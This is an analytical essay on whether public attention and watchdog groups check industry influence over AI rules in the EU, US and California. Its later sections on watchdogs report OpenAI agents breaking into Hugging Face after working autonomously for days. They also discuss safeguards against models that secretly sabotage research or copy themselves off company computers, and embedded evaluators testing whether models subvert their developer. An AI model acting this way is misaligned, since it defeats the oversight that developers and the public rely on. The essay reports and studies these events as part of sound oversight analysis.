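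The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on November 25, 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration and describes the Commission's review of the standards as meaningful. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the accompanying suggestions two days later. The finding concerns the Commission's supervision of the process, so it does not establish whether companies obtained weaker standards.

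There is not yet a result to judge. In February 2026 the Commission said it had not cited any harmonized standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal and was concerned about the delay. It had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. By October it had also proposed a new standardization regulation to replace the 2012 one, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a technology policy group.

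There is good evidence that industry influences JTC 21, but not that it has captured the committee. Few people follow the committee, though Euronews covered the campaigners' count in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025). Low attention is still hard to call the cause of industry's influence, because membership fees, travel costs and the need for technical experts would favor large companies even if the committee were well known. The EU pays four groups to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in all its standards work, but none of them has a vote. The trade unions' average grant is €366,000 a year.

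One hint that attention helps is that the Commission told the campaigners JTC 21 clearly has more civil society experts than committees working on other safety laws. AI's high profile may be the reason. If CEN and CENELEC began publishing members' employers, a researcher could compare drafts written before and after.

### Who shaped the Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Commission's AI Office appointed outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, to chair the drafting. The office received 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 people and organizations expressed interest in taking part.

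Companies had an advantage anyway. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that model developers attended their own workshops with the chairs, without the other participants. Its later report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, argues that large technology companies used their position to weaken the rules.

Separate meetings are good evidence of unequal access, but greater access doesn't guarantee influence. Meta's refusal to sign the final Code in July 2025 is some evidence that it didn't control the outcome, though companies may also object to win more concessions. A better test would be to list each provision that weakened between the first published draft and the final text, then check whether companies had asked for the change and whether the chairs gave another reason for it.

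Until someone does this thoroughly, the effect of companies' privileged access to the Code process will remain uncertain. Low attention is an especially poor explanation for that access, because about three times as many people and organizations signed up for the process as commented on the American consultation about open models. The design of the process gave companies their advantage, and more public attention would not have got anyone else into those workshops.

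### What insiders say about influence

Official records leave out informal conversations, so some researchers have asked the people involved. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how industry influences American policy for general-purpose AI and what outcomes would count as capture. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too much.

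| Channel of influence | Experts who identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or affecting which issues officials take up | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status, when officials defer to prestigious people | 7 |
| Media capture, or influence over news coverage | 7 |

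These numbers show how many experts thought of each channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Lobbying is easy to see and name, so it may rank higher than its use or effectiveness warrants. The interviews also predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

The top answer matters most for attention because low attention may be partly a result of companies' power if they can affect which issues officials consider, as Morgan and Ibsen argued about business in general. But fewer than half of the experts named influence over the media, so most apparently thought companies had more direct ways to get what they wanted.

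Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research independently of industry, and giving civil society more access to policymaking. Only some of these measures depend on public attention. For example, an agency can hire engineers without it.

### When officials act against the companies

The quick change in American AI policy in June 2026 is hard to reconcile with a captured government. The Trump administration had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety and tried to stop states from regulating AI, and much of the industry had bet that approach would continue. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting, describes the change that came after Anthropic and OpenAI produced powerful new models.

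Early in June, the president signed an order that set up a voluntary process for vetting advanced models. Before officials put it into effect, the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, which blocked the company from releasing its new product. Later that month, the White House pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of administration-approved partners. On June 26, it partly lifted the controls on Anthropic's most advanced model but kept Fable 5 blocked, without explaining why.

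Critics objected to the method as much as the aim. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and said the government had neither prepared nor hired the experts it needed. He thought the result was close to a moratorium on new models. In *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, the R Street Institute (2026) quotes its fellow Adam Thierer, who said the vetting was "not voluntary at all" and feared that officials would punish companies they disliked. Their agreement is more persuasive because they come from different political camps, though R Street is libertarian and would be wary of most licensing.

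When outsiders can't see how officials make decisions, the usual worry is that companies will win favors quietly. But officials can also punish companies quietly. In this episode, industry representatives told Politico that they were reluctant to press the White House for answers in case it responded with more controls. One adviser said companies were "walking on eggshells", a fear they would not have of a regulator they had captured.

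The controls could still have resulted from capture by one company at another's expense, the kind Stigler described. Thierer thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic", and a competitor might have gained from that. But neither article reports that a competitor asked for the controls, and a few weeks later OpenAI faced restrictions too. Officials may simply have been alarmed by what the models could do.

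The unpublished request about Britain's AI Security Institute is harder to classify as capture. It may have spared developers some trouble, but the administration made the request, and nobody has shown that a developer wanted it. On present evidence, it was an exercise of official power, and it is unclear how much it suited or annoyed the companies.

The June decisions show no industry influence or capture. Low attention did not cause them either, since Politico was reporting on them within days. The decisions lacked a published procedure with reasons that outsiders could check. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process". Companies that have lost a product launch to an unexplained decision may want open rules as much as their critics do.

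## Would more public attention produce better AI rules?

Members of Congress side with their donors more often when a disaster dominates the news, and they work harder for voters whose newspapers cover them. More attention to AI rules might therefore lead officials to put voters ahead of donors more often. But attention also draws lobbyists and party leaders into a negotiation, and some observers of American politics think Congress compromises best when few people are watching.

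### The case for quiet

In *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress*, a June 2021 post in the newsletter Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon argue that Congress passes bipartisan laws "not despite a lack of public attention, but because of it". They call this idea "Secret Congress".

Their reasoning is that voters give the president credit for a popular, well-known law, and that how people vote for Congress depends heavily on what they think of the president. A Republican who helps pass a well-known bill under a Democratic president therefore hurts other Republicans, and may lose a primary to someone who promises to fight harder. If few voters have heard of the bill, passing it doesn't look like a win for the president, so the Republican can safely support it.

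Yglesias and Bazelon list laws that passed with large majorities and little publicity, including a rewrite of federal school policy, $305 billion for infrastructure over five years, and a ban on plastic microbeads in beauty products. Famous bills on gun background checks and immigration failed. They also cite the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that the parties disagree more about a proposal when the president champions it.

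Lee's finding supports part of the argument, since a president's campaign can make a bill famous. The list of laws is weaker evidence. Journalists prefer to cover conflict, so a bill may get little coverage because both parties support it, whether or not the lack of coverage helped them agree. The list also leaves out the many obscure bills that Congress never passed.

Some bipartisan laws were big news, too. The Dreier Roundtable, a politics blog at Claremont McKenna College, quotes a list by New York Times writer David Leonhardt that includes laws on infrastructure, semiconductor chips and gun violence, and one that combined aid to Ukraine with a forced sale of TikTok. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote on state AI laws was also bipartisan and well covered.

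The theory also predicts only whether a bill will pass, not its quality. Yglesias and Bazelon advise advocates to educate congressional staff and help interested members instead of launching hashtag campaigns, but companies can follow that advice at least as well as safety groups can.

Making a procedure more visible doesn't always help the public. In Foreign Affairs, D'Angelo and Ranalli discuss a reform that let House members demand recorded votes on amendments. The reform allowed both constituents and outside groups to see how each member voted. If lobbyists check the record and voters don't, recording votes may strengthen the lobbyists.

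### An invented politician and a real petition

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on what happens when politicians do raise the subject of AI. The participants, 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy, answered between October 10 and November 4, 2024.

They randomly assigned 8,114 people to read one of three short speeches by an invented politician. The other 3,304 read none.

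- In the optimistic speech, the politician said that automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised policies to promote them.
- In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
- In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Readers had to correctly answer questions about the speech they had read before they could continue. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave reasons, and chose policies from a list. Next, they could pick one of three petitions that the researchers had posted on Change.org, or decline to sign any. Each petition took the same position as one of the speeches.

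Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each speech changed those figures.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3.0 points |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No significant change |

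The speeches moved opinions in the expected directions. The pessimistic one also made people 12 points more likely to give job losses as a reason. Support for regulating AI or breaking up large technology companies rose slightly after every speech, even the optimistic one. But no speech made people significantly more willing to sign a petition, and two made them less willing. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, which would help explain why politicians hesitate to campaign on it.

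That conclusion is broader than the results. The pessimistic speech most resembles a campaign for stricter rules, and it did not reduce willingness to sign. Among people over 65 it raised willingness by 6.7 points, though the researchers examined a dozen subgroups, so this result could be due to chance. After the other two speeches, willingness fell by about 5 points in the United States and by 1 to 3 points in Germany and Italy, where the drop was not significant. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries, so the experiment doesn't show whether Americans react differently.

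The design could also explain some of the drop. Each petition repeated much of one of the speeches, so people who had just read a speech may have found the petitions less interesting. People without clear prior views accounted for most of the drop, and a speech about uncertain effects may have left them less sure what to ask for.

Raising the subject did not push people to extremes. Battiston and colleagues measured polarization with the index

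4 × O × P

where O and P are the shares of people who chose the optimistic and the pessimistic petition, out of everyone who chose one. The index is 1 if people split evenly between the two and 0 if nobody picks one of them. Among people who read no speech, 12% of the whole group chose the optimistic petition and 17% the pessimistic one, out of the 45% who chose any. That gives 4 × 12/45 × 17/45, or about 0.40. The balanced speech lowered the index by about 0.1, mainly because fewer people chose the optimistic petition.

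This is some evidence against the fear that publicity would split voters over AI. But the invented politician had no party, so the experiment can't show what would happen if Republicans and Democrats took opposite sides. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers expected early beliefs about technology to become a foundation for political movements.

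The speeches had no lasting effect on policy preferences. The differences between the groups had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later. A single speech is a weak treatment, and the American election and the fall of the German government happened between the two surveys.

### What a petition can and cannot measure

Signing a petition is better evidence of commitment than answering a survey question, because people have to leave the survey, open another site and give their name. In the experiment, about 43% of respondents said they would sign, and about 3% did, or one in 15 of those who had said yes. The survey company would not let the researchers put the link next to the question, so people could sign only at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number who did.

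The researchers also couldn't match the signatures on Change.org to the speeches, so the finding about mobilization is about what people said they would do. If the balanced speech reduced real signatures by the same proportion as stated intentions, it would have led to about two fewer signatures per 1,000 people.

Of the 320 people willing to sign a petition, 52% chose the balanced one, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the population would be 6.8 million signatures in the United States. That estimate is too high, because the respondents were paid and shown a petition that most people would never come across.

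People can also sign a petition without changing their views much. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which AI systems tried to persuade people about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing rose by 16 to 24 percentage points, depending on the strategy, but some strategies barely changed support for the petitions. Changing minds and getting people to act seem to be partly separate tasks, so it is less surprising that Battiston's speeches changed minds without getting people to act. These participants were paid too, so they may have listened more patiently than most people would.

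The number of signatures on a petition is a weak measure of its influence. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) notes that some neighborhood petitions on Change.org with tens of supporters persuade a decision-maker, while global ones draw hundreds of thousands. A petition also can't show whether people will change their vote, call a legislator, or keep up the pressure for months while a bill goes through committees.

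### Two California bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two AI safety bills that California's legislature passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, on September 29, 2025.

SB 1047 attracted "a massive amount of media and lobbying attention", according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. Its supporters included Nobel laureates, Hollywood actors and Elon Musk. AI companies, venture capital firms, San Francisco's mayor and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed it. A Senate analysis listed more than three times as many opponents as supporters, Pluribus News reported. The bill still passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024).

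SB 53 went through more quietly, and an early version passed the Senate 37 to 0. But some of the industry's largest names spent millions on a late effort to stop it, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

The bills differed in much more than the amount of attention they received. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gives the details of both in its analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025.

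| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Safety duties and liability | Publishing and reporting safety information |
| New state board | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Required | Removed before the final vote |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic's position | Cautious support | Endorsed it |
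| Official expert report beforehand | No | Yes, June 2025 |
| Result | Vetoed | Signed |

Under SB 1047, penalties for a model trained with $100 million of computing could have reached $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so companies had much less reason to fight it. Meta called SB 53 a positive step, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, although several business groups still opposed it.

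The expert report also made SB 53 easier to sign. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but said any law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He then set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025 and revised it after the group reported in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. When Newsom signed the bill, the California Governor's Office (2025) presented it as building on the report.

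But Newsom's stated reasons don't fully explain why he treated the bills differently. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 also covers only models above a very high computing threshold, and puts its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The working group had warned against thresholds based on developer size. A narrow scope does less harm in a law that mostly requires companies to publish information, so Newsom may have been consistent. SB 53's lighter duties and the weaker opposition to it probably mattered more to his decision than its scope.

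The last changes to SB 53 show what can be lost in a quieter process. Legislators amended the bill on September 5, six days before the hearing. To satisfy opponents, they had removed several provisions, including independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, and whistleblower protection for contractors. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The working group's report had emphasized independent evaluation, so it doesn't explain why the audits were removed. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Industry groups had asked for changes openly, and the committee listed their requests publicly, so this is ordinary bargaining, not proof of capture. Still, few people outside the negotiation could have reacted in time.

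The fight over SB 1047 led to Newsom's veto, which led to the working group whose report shaped SB 53. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, and without that fight he might never have asked for the report. These two bills therefore don't show that AI legislation does better without public attention.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 was better than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have restrained companies much more, but it never became law. SB 53 did, and Anthropic argued that without it, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* notes that New York's proposed law would have required companies to report incidents showing an increased risk of serious harm, while SB 53 mostly requires reports after the harm has happened. Which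 California bill was better depends partly on whether a modest law makes a stronger one easier to pass later or leads legislators to feel they have finished.

### Jobs and children, or catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for campaigning organizations, argue that campaigners who want public attention for AI should talk about harms people can picture in their own lives rather than human extinction. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations directly on messages about AI.

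An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each displaying four messages, and chose the message most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition, and the one least likely to. This method, called MaxDiff, forces people to choose between messages that they might all rate highly if asked about each separately.

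Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Results for mental health were less clear because one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average.

MaxDiff ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that any of them would move people to act. Battiston's experiment compared a message about jobs with no message, and the pessimistic speech made people no more willing to sign a petition. Both results can hold if jobs are the best theme for a message about AI but reading one message has very little effect. Trippenbach's own focus groups are consistent with this, since people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

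News of a specific harm seems to draw more attention than efforts to warn people about risk. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the British government's 2023 AI safety summit and other events meant to raise concern about catastrophic risk. Searches rose in August 2025 after news reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

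Trippenbach and colleagues share the worry that attention won this way goes to the most vivid harms, and that legislators then address only those. But they expect some of the remedies to spread. A law written after a teenager's death could require safety tests before release and independent audits, and impose liability, all of which would also help with catastrophic risks. They compare this with the way worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They accept that a campaign could instead end in age limits for chatbots or parental controls, which would calm the public and leave everything else unchanged. A campaign could also lead companies to dismiss concern about AI as a moral panic.

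Whether a rule prompted by one AI harm also addresses others depends on what it requires. A rule that outsiders must test a model before release could cover both dangerous advice to teenagers and help with biological weapons, but an age limit could not. Hardly any rule that legislators would write in response to a child's death would protect model weights from theft by employees, the subject of Anthropic's 2025 footnote. Publicity about chatbots would have drawn little more attention to Anthropic's decision.

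### A few people at the right moment

Broad public attention can push officials to take up an issue, but a small, informed group is better suited to scrutinizing the details. The public as a whole can't follow a bill through its amendments and is unlikely to care about the difference between two definitions of risk.

A few dozen people can produce better AI rules. The experts who objected to the international definition of risk in Europe, and the readers who objected to the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, understood what they were objecting to and also had something the decision-maker wanted, such as their expertise or their business. Greenblatt understood the 2025 footnote just as well, but Anthropic had no pressing reason to reverse it for him.

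When SB 53 was about to lose its audit clause, a rise in the share of Americans who call AI the country's most important problem would not have drawn any legislator's attention to it. A few groups that had read the amendments and could reach Wiener or the governor's staff that week would have had a better chance of saving the clause, though they might still have failed. Broad public concern could have made these groups harder to ignore, since legislators listen more carefully to experts who seem to speak for voters.

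Relying on informed groups is risky because companies are usually among the best informed. Attention from specialists protects the public only if some of them work outside the industry and see the text while it can still change. California requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before the vote. That may be enough for a lobbyist who has followed the bill for months, but far too short for anyone hearing about the bill for the first time.

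## Can watchdog groups catch what the public misses?

Watchdog groups outside the industry follow AI rules all year. They read the safety policies and system cards that almost nobody else opens, and they complain publicly when a company seems to break its commitments.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) is the classic account of this kind of oversight. Critics had complained that Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies because it rarely investigated them. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress mostly supervised agencies in another way.

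Under "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, by reading documents, visiting sites and holding hearings. Under "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, object to them and seek a remedy. Legislators then spend their time on the complaints.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms to patrols. Legislators on patrol spend most of their time on decisions that harm nobody, and they still miss many harmful ones because they examine only a sample. With a fire alarm, the people affected search for problems at their own expense, and legislators get credit for fixing something voters care about.

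An interest group can also raise a false alarm to delay a rule it dislikes, and a well-organized industry can complain more often than the public can. An alarm works only if somebody is watching and can see enough to recognize a problem, other people believe the warning, and an authority responds.

A chain like this can be no more reliable than its weakest step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the first three steps succeeds 90% of the time but the last, getting a response, succeeds only 10% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds about 7% of the time. Perfect watching would raise that to 8%, while a 50% chance of a response would raise it to 36%. So hiring more people to read policies may achieve little if nobody answers their complaints. Hall and Miler (2008) noted that political scientists knew far less about why individual legislators step in than about the procedures for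 raising alarms.

Congress gave outsiders legal ways to raise problems with agencies, for example by requiring agencies to consider public comments and letting people sue. But outsiders have no general right to inspect how an AI company applies its safety framework, and the company doesn't have to answer their objections.

### Reading what companies publish

The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them.

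Changes to a document are easy to find. A tracker saves a copy of each version and marks how it differs from the last. ConductAtlas, a commercial service still active in October 2026, advertises an automated tracker that takes daily snapshots, compares them clause by clause, rates how serious each change is and alerts customers. Such software would presumably have caught Anthropic's 2025 footnote within a day, though it might well have rated the change as minor, as Anthropic did.

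Comparing a company's promises with its conduct takes more work. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how the Midas Project did this with Google. On February 12, 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run new risk evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance", so the group asked whether Google had published any.

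A Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had evaluated the model further and found it safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model all along, which is plausible, but only Google knows which model it was.

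Precise promises are easier to check. In its August 2025 framework, xAI ruled out deploying a model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Readers can judge that excuse without the inside information they would need to judge Google's.

Some trackers test AI models instead of reading company policies. AI Watchman, an academic system, repeatedly asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues and records when they refuse to answer. Its developers, Dai, Lurie and colleagues, found evidence that it can detect unannounced changes in company policy. This method would not detect changes to an internal security policy, which has no visible effect on a chatbot's answers.

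The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index works more slowly and reaches more people. For the July 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey of the companies. They arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged the grades.

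Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition, and xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh.

An index like this turns decisions that weren't newsworthy on their own into news, because it has familiar names, a ranking and a publication date. Axios covered the July edition as a story about companies retreating from their safety promises, and the institute says The New York Times and Reuters were among the outlets that featured the previous one.

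The index comes out only about twice a year, though. The July edition missed the clause on hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 because staff stopped collecting evidence on June 3. Anthropic published the clause and partly reversed it before the index appeared. The grades are also hard to check, because each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index is easier to check, since its *OpenAI Transparency Report* explains each point it awards. But one of those points is for disclosing the name of the company's web crawler, which matters little for safety.

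### The GPT-5.3-Codex alarm

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but it applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking tests. Fortune reported the rating the same day.

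The dispute was over a different set of safeguards, meant to stop a model that secretly works against its developer. Such a model could sabotage research or copy itself off the company's computers while staff were using it. Near the end of the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which would not meet the standard for a safeguard against this risk.

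OpenAI added a note explaining why it had released the model anyway. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model rated High for cybersecurity needed these safeguards. According to the note, OpenAI had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which could be illegal under California's SB 53. The law came into force in January and requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation in Fortune on February 10, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, since its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy. Fortune later changed the headline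 and moved OpenAI's denial higher in the story.

Fortune seems to have been the only large outlet to cover the accusation that week. Specialists mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher said that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

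The critics have the better argument on the wording. OpenAI concedes in its note that the framework could be read as requiring the safeguards, and outsiders can only hold a company to what it has published. OpenAI may have meant something narrower, but it could have amended the text before the release.

OpenAI was also inconsistent about uncertainty. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out dangerous abilities, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy while admitting it had no robust test for this and was relying on substitutes. The same system card reports that American government testers saw the model keep making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks over "tens of hours of analysis". The testers were experts guiding the model, so this doesn't prove that it could work alone, but it is a reason for caution.

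A representative of California's attorney general told Fortune that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty or official finding about GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan reported that the models responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, had worked independently for days. Johnston pointed out that OpenAI had excused itself in February by saying its model lacked this kind of autonomy, and asked, "where are the safeguards now".

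Several experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI promises to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed with the experts but said the definition was vague, since it requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

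The break-in shows that the Midas Project had been warning about the right kind of danger, but it doesn't prove that the group was right about February, because different models were involved. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16, about nine months after the warning.

Careful readers had noticed the weakness even earlier. When OpenAI adopted this version of the framework in April 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the framework's plans for safeguards against misaligned models inadequate and said the text was not much of a commitment. So specialists were watching, the documents were public and informed people believed the warning, but it drew little public attention.

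### Evaluators inside the companies

A watchdog that reads only published documents would not have found the American request about Britain's AI Security Institute. Watchdogs can learn about secret decisions only from someone with inside access.

For years, companies have let outside groups test their models, but often for very short periods. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, according to miclchen's list of such tests, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5.

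In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Evaluators with this access are called embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of the two companies' arrangements differ considerably.

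| Evaluator | What it does | What the company may do to its findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to subvert their developer | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay, and decline to confirm what employees said |
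| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Redact non-public information, ask for a delay and block all results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies what happens inside models during training | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay; its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

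Companies have good reasons for some of these powers. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication because a report might describe a security flaw that hackers could use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay does more harm if the company releases the model in the meantime.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce found the same tendency in a similar model, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but it could not tell the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges this and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

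Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of what chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, made a more practical objection in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two groups seem able to talk to employees. Conversations with staff "help you find your blind spots", she said. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that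 it expects to deepen these relationships.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But METR lacks two advantages that bank examiners have: the examiners work for an authority that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't end the arrangement. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier project with several developers, any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. METR also let companies redact non-public information and explicitly mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

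Redactions have not always mattered much. METR (2025) reported one material edit after OpenAI reviewed METR's post about the company's open models. METR removed a comparison with an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, and its conclusions stayed the same.

Evaluators can also attract attention that trackers can't. In November, METR published a report on how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its development of new models. According to NPR, the report raised concern about AI systems building their successors and led to calls for regulation.

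### Who pays the auditor

A company that chooses its own evaluators can decide not to invite them back. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose a customer.

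The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system, in which the researchers chose the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other plants kept the old system. Independent staff measured pollution at plants in both groups to find the true levels.

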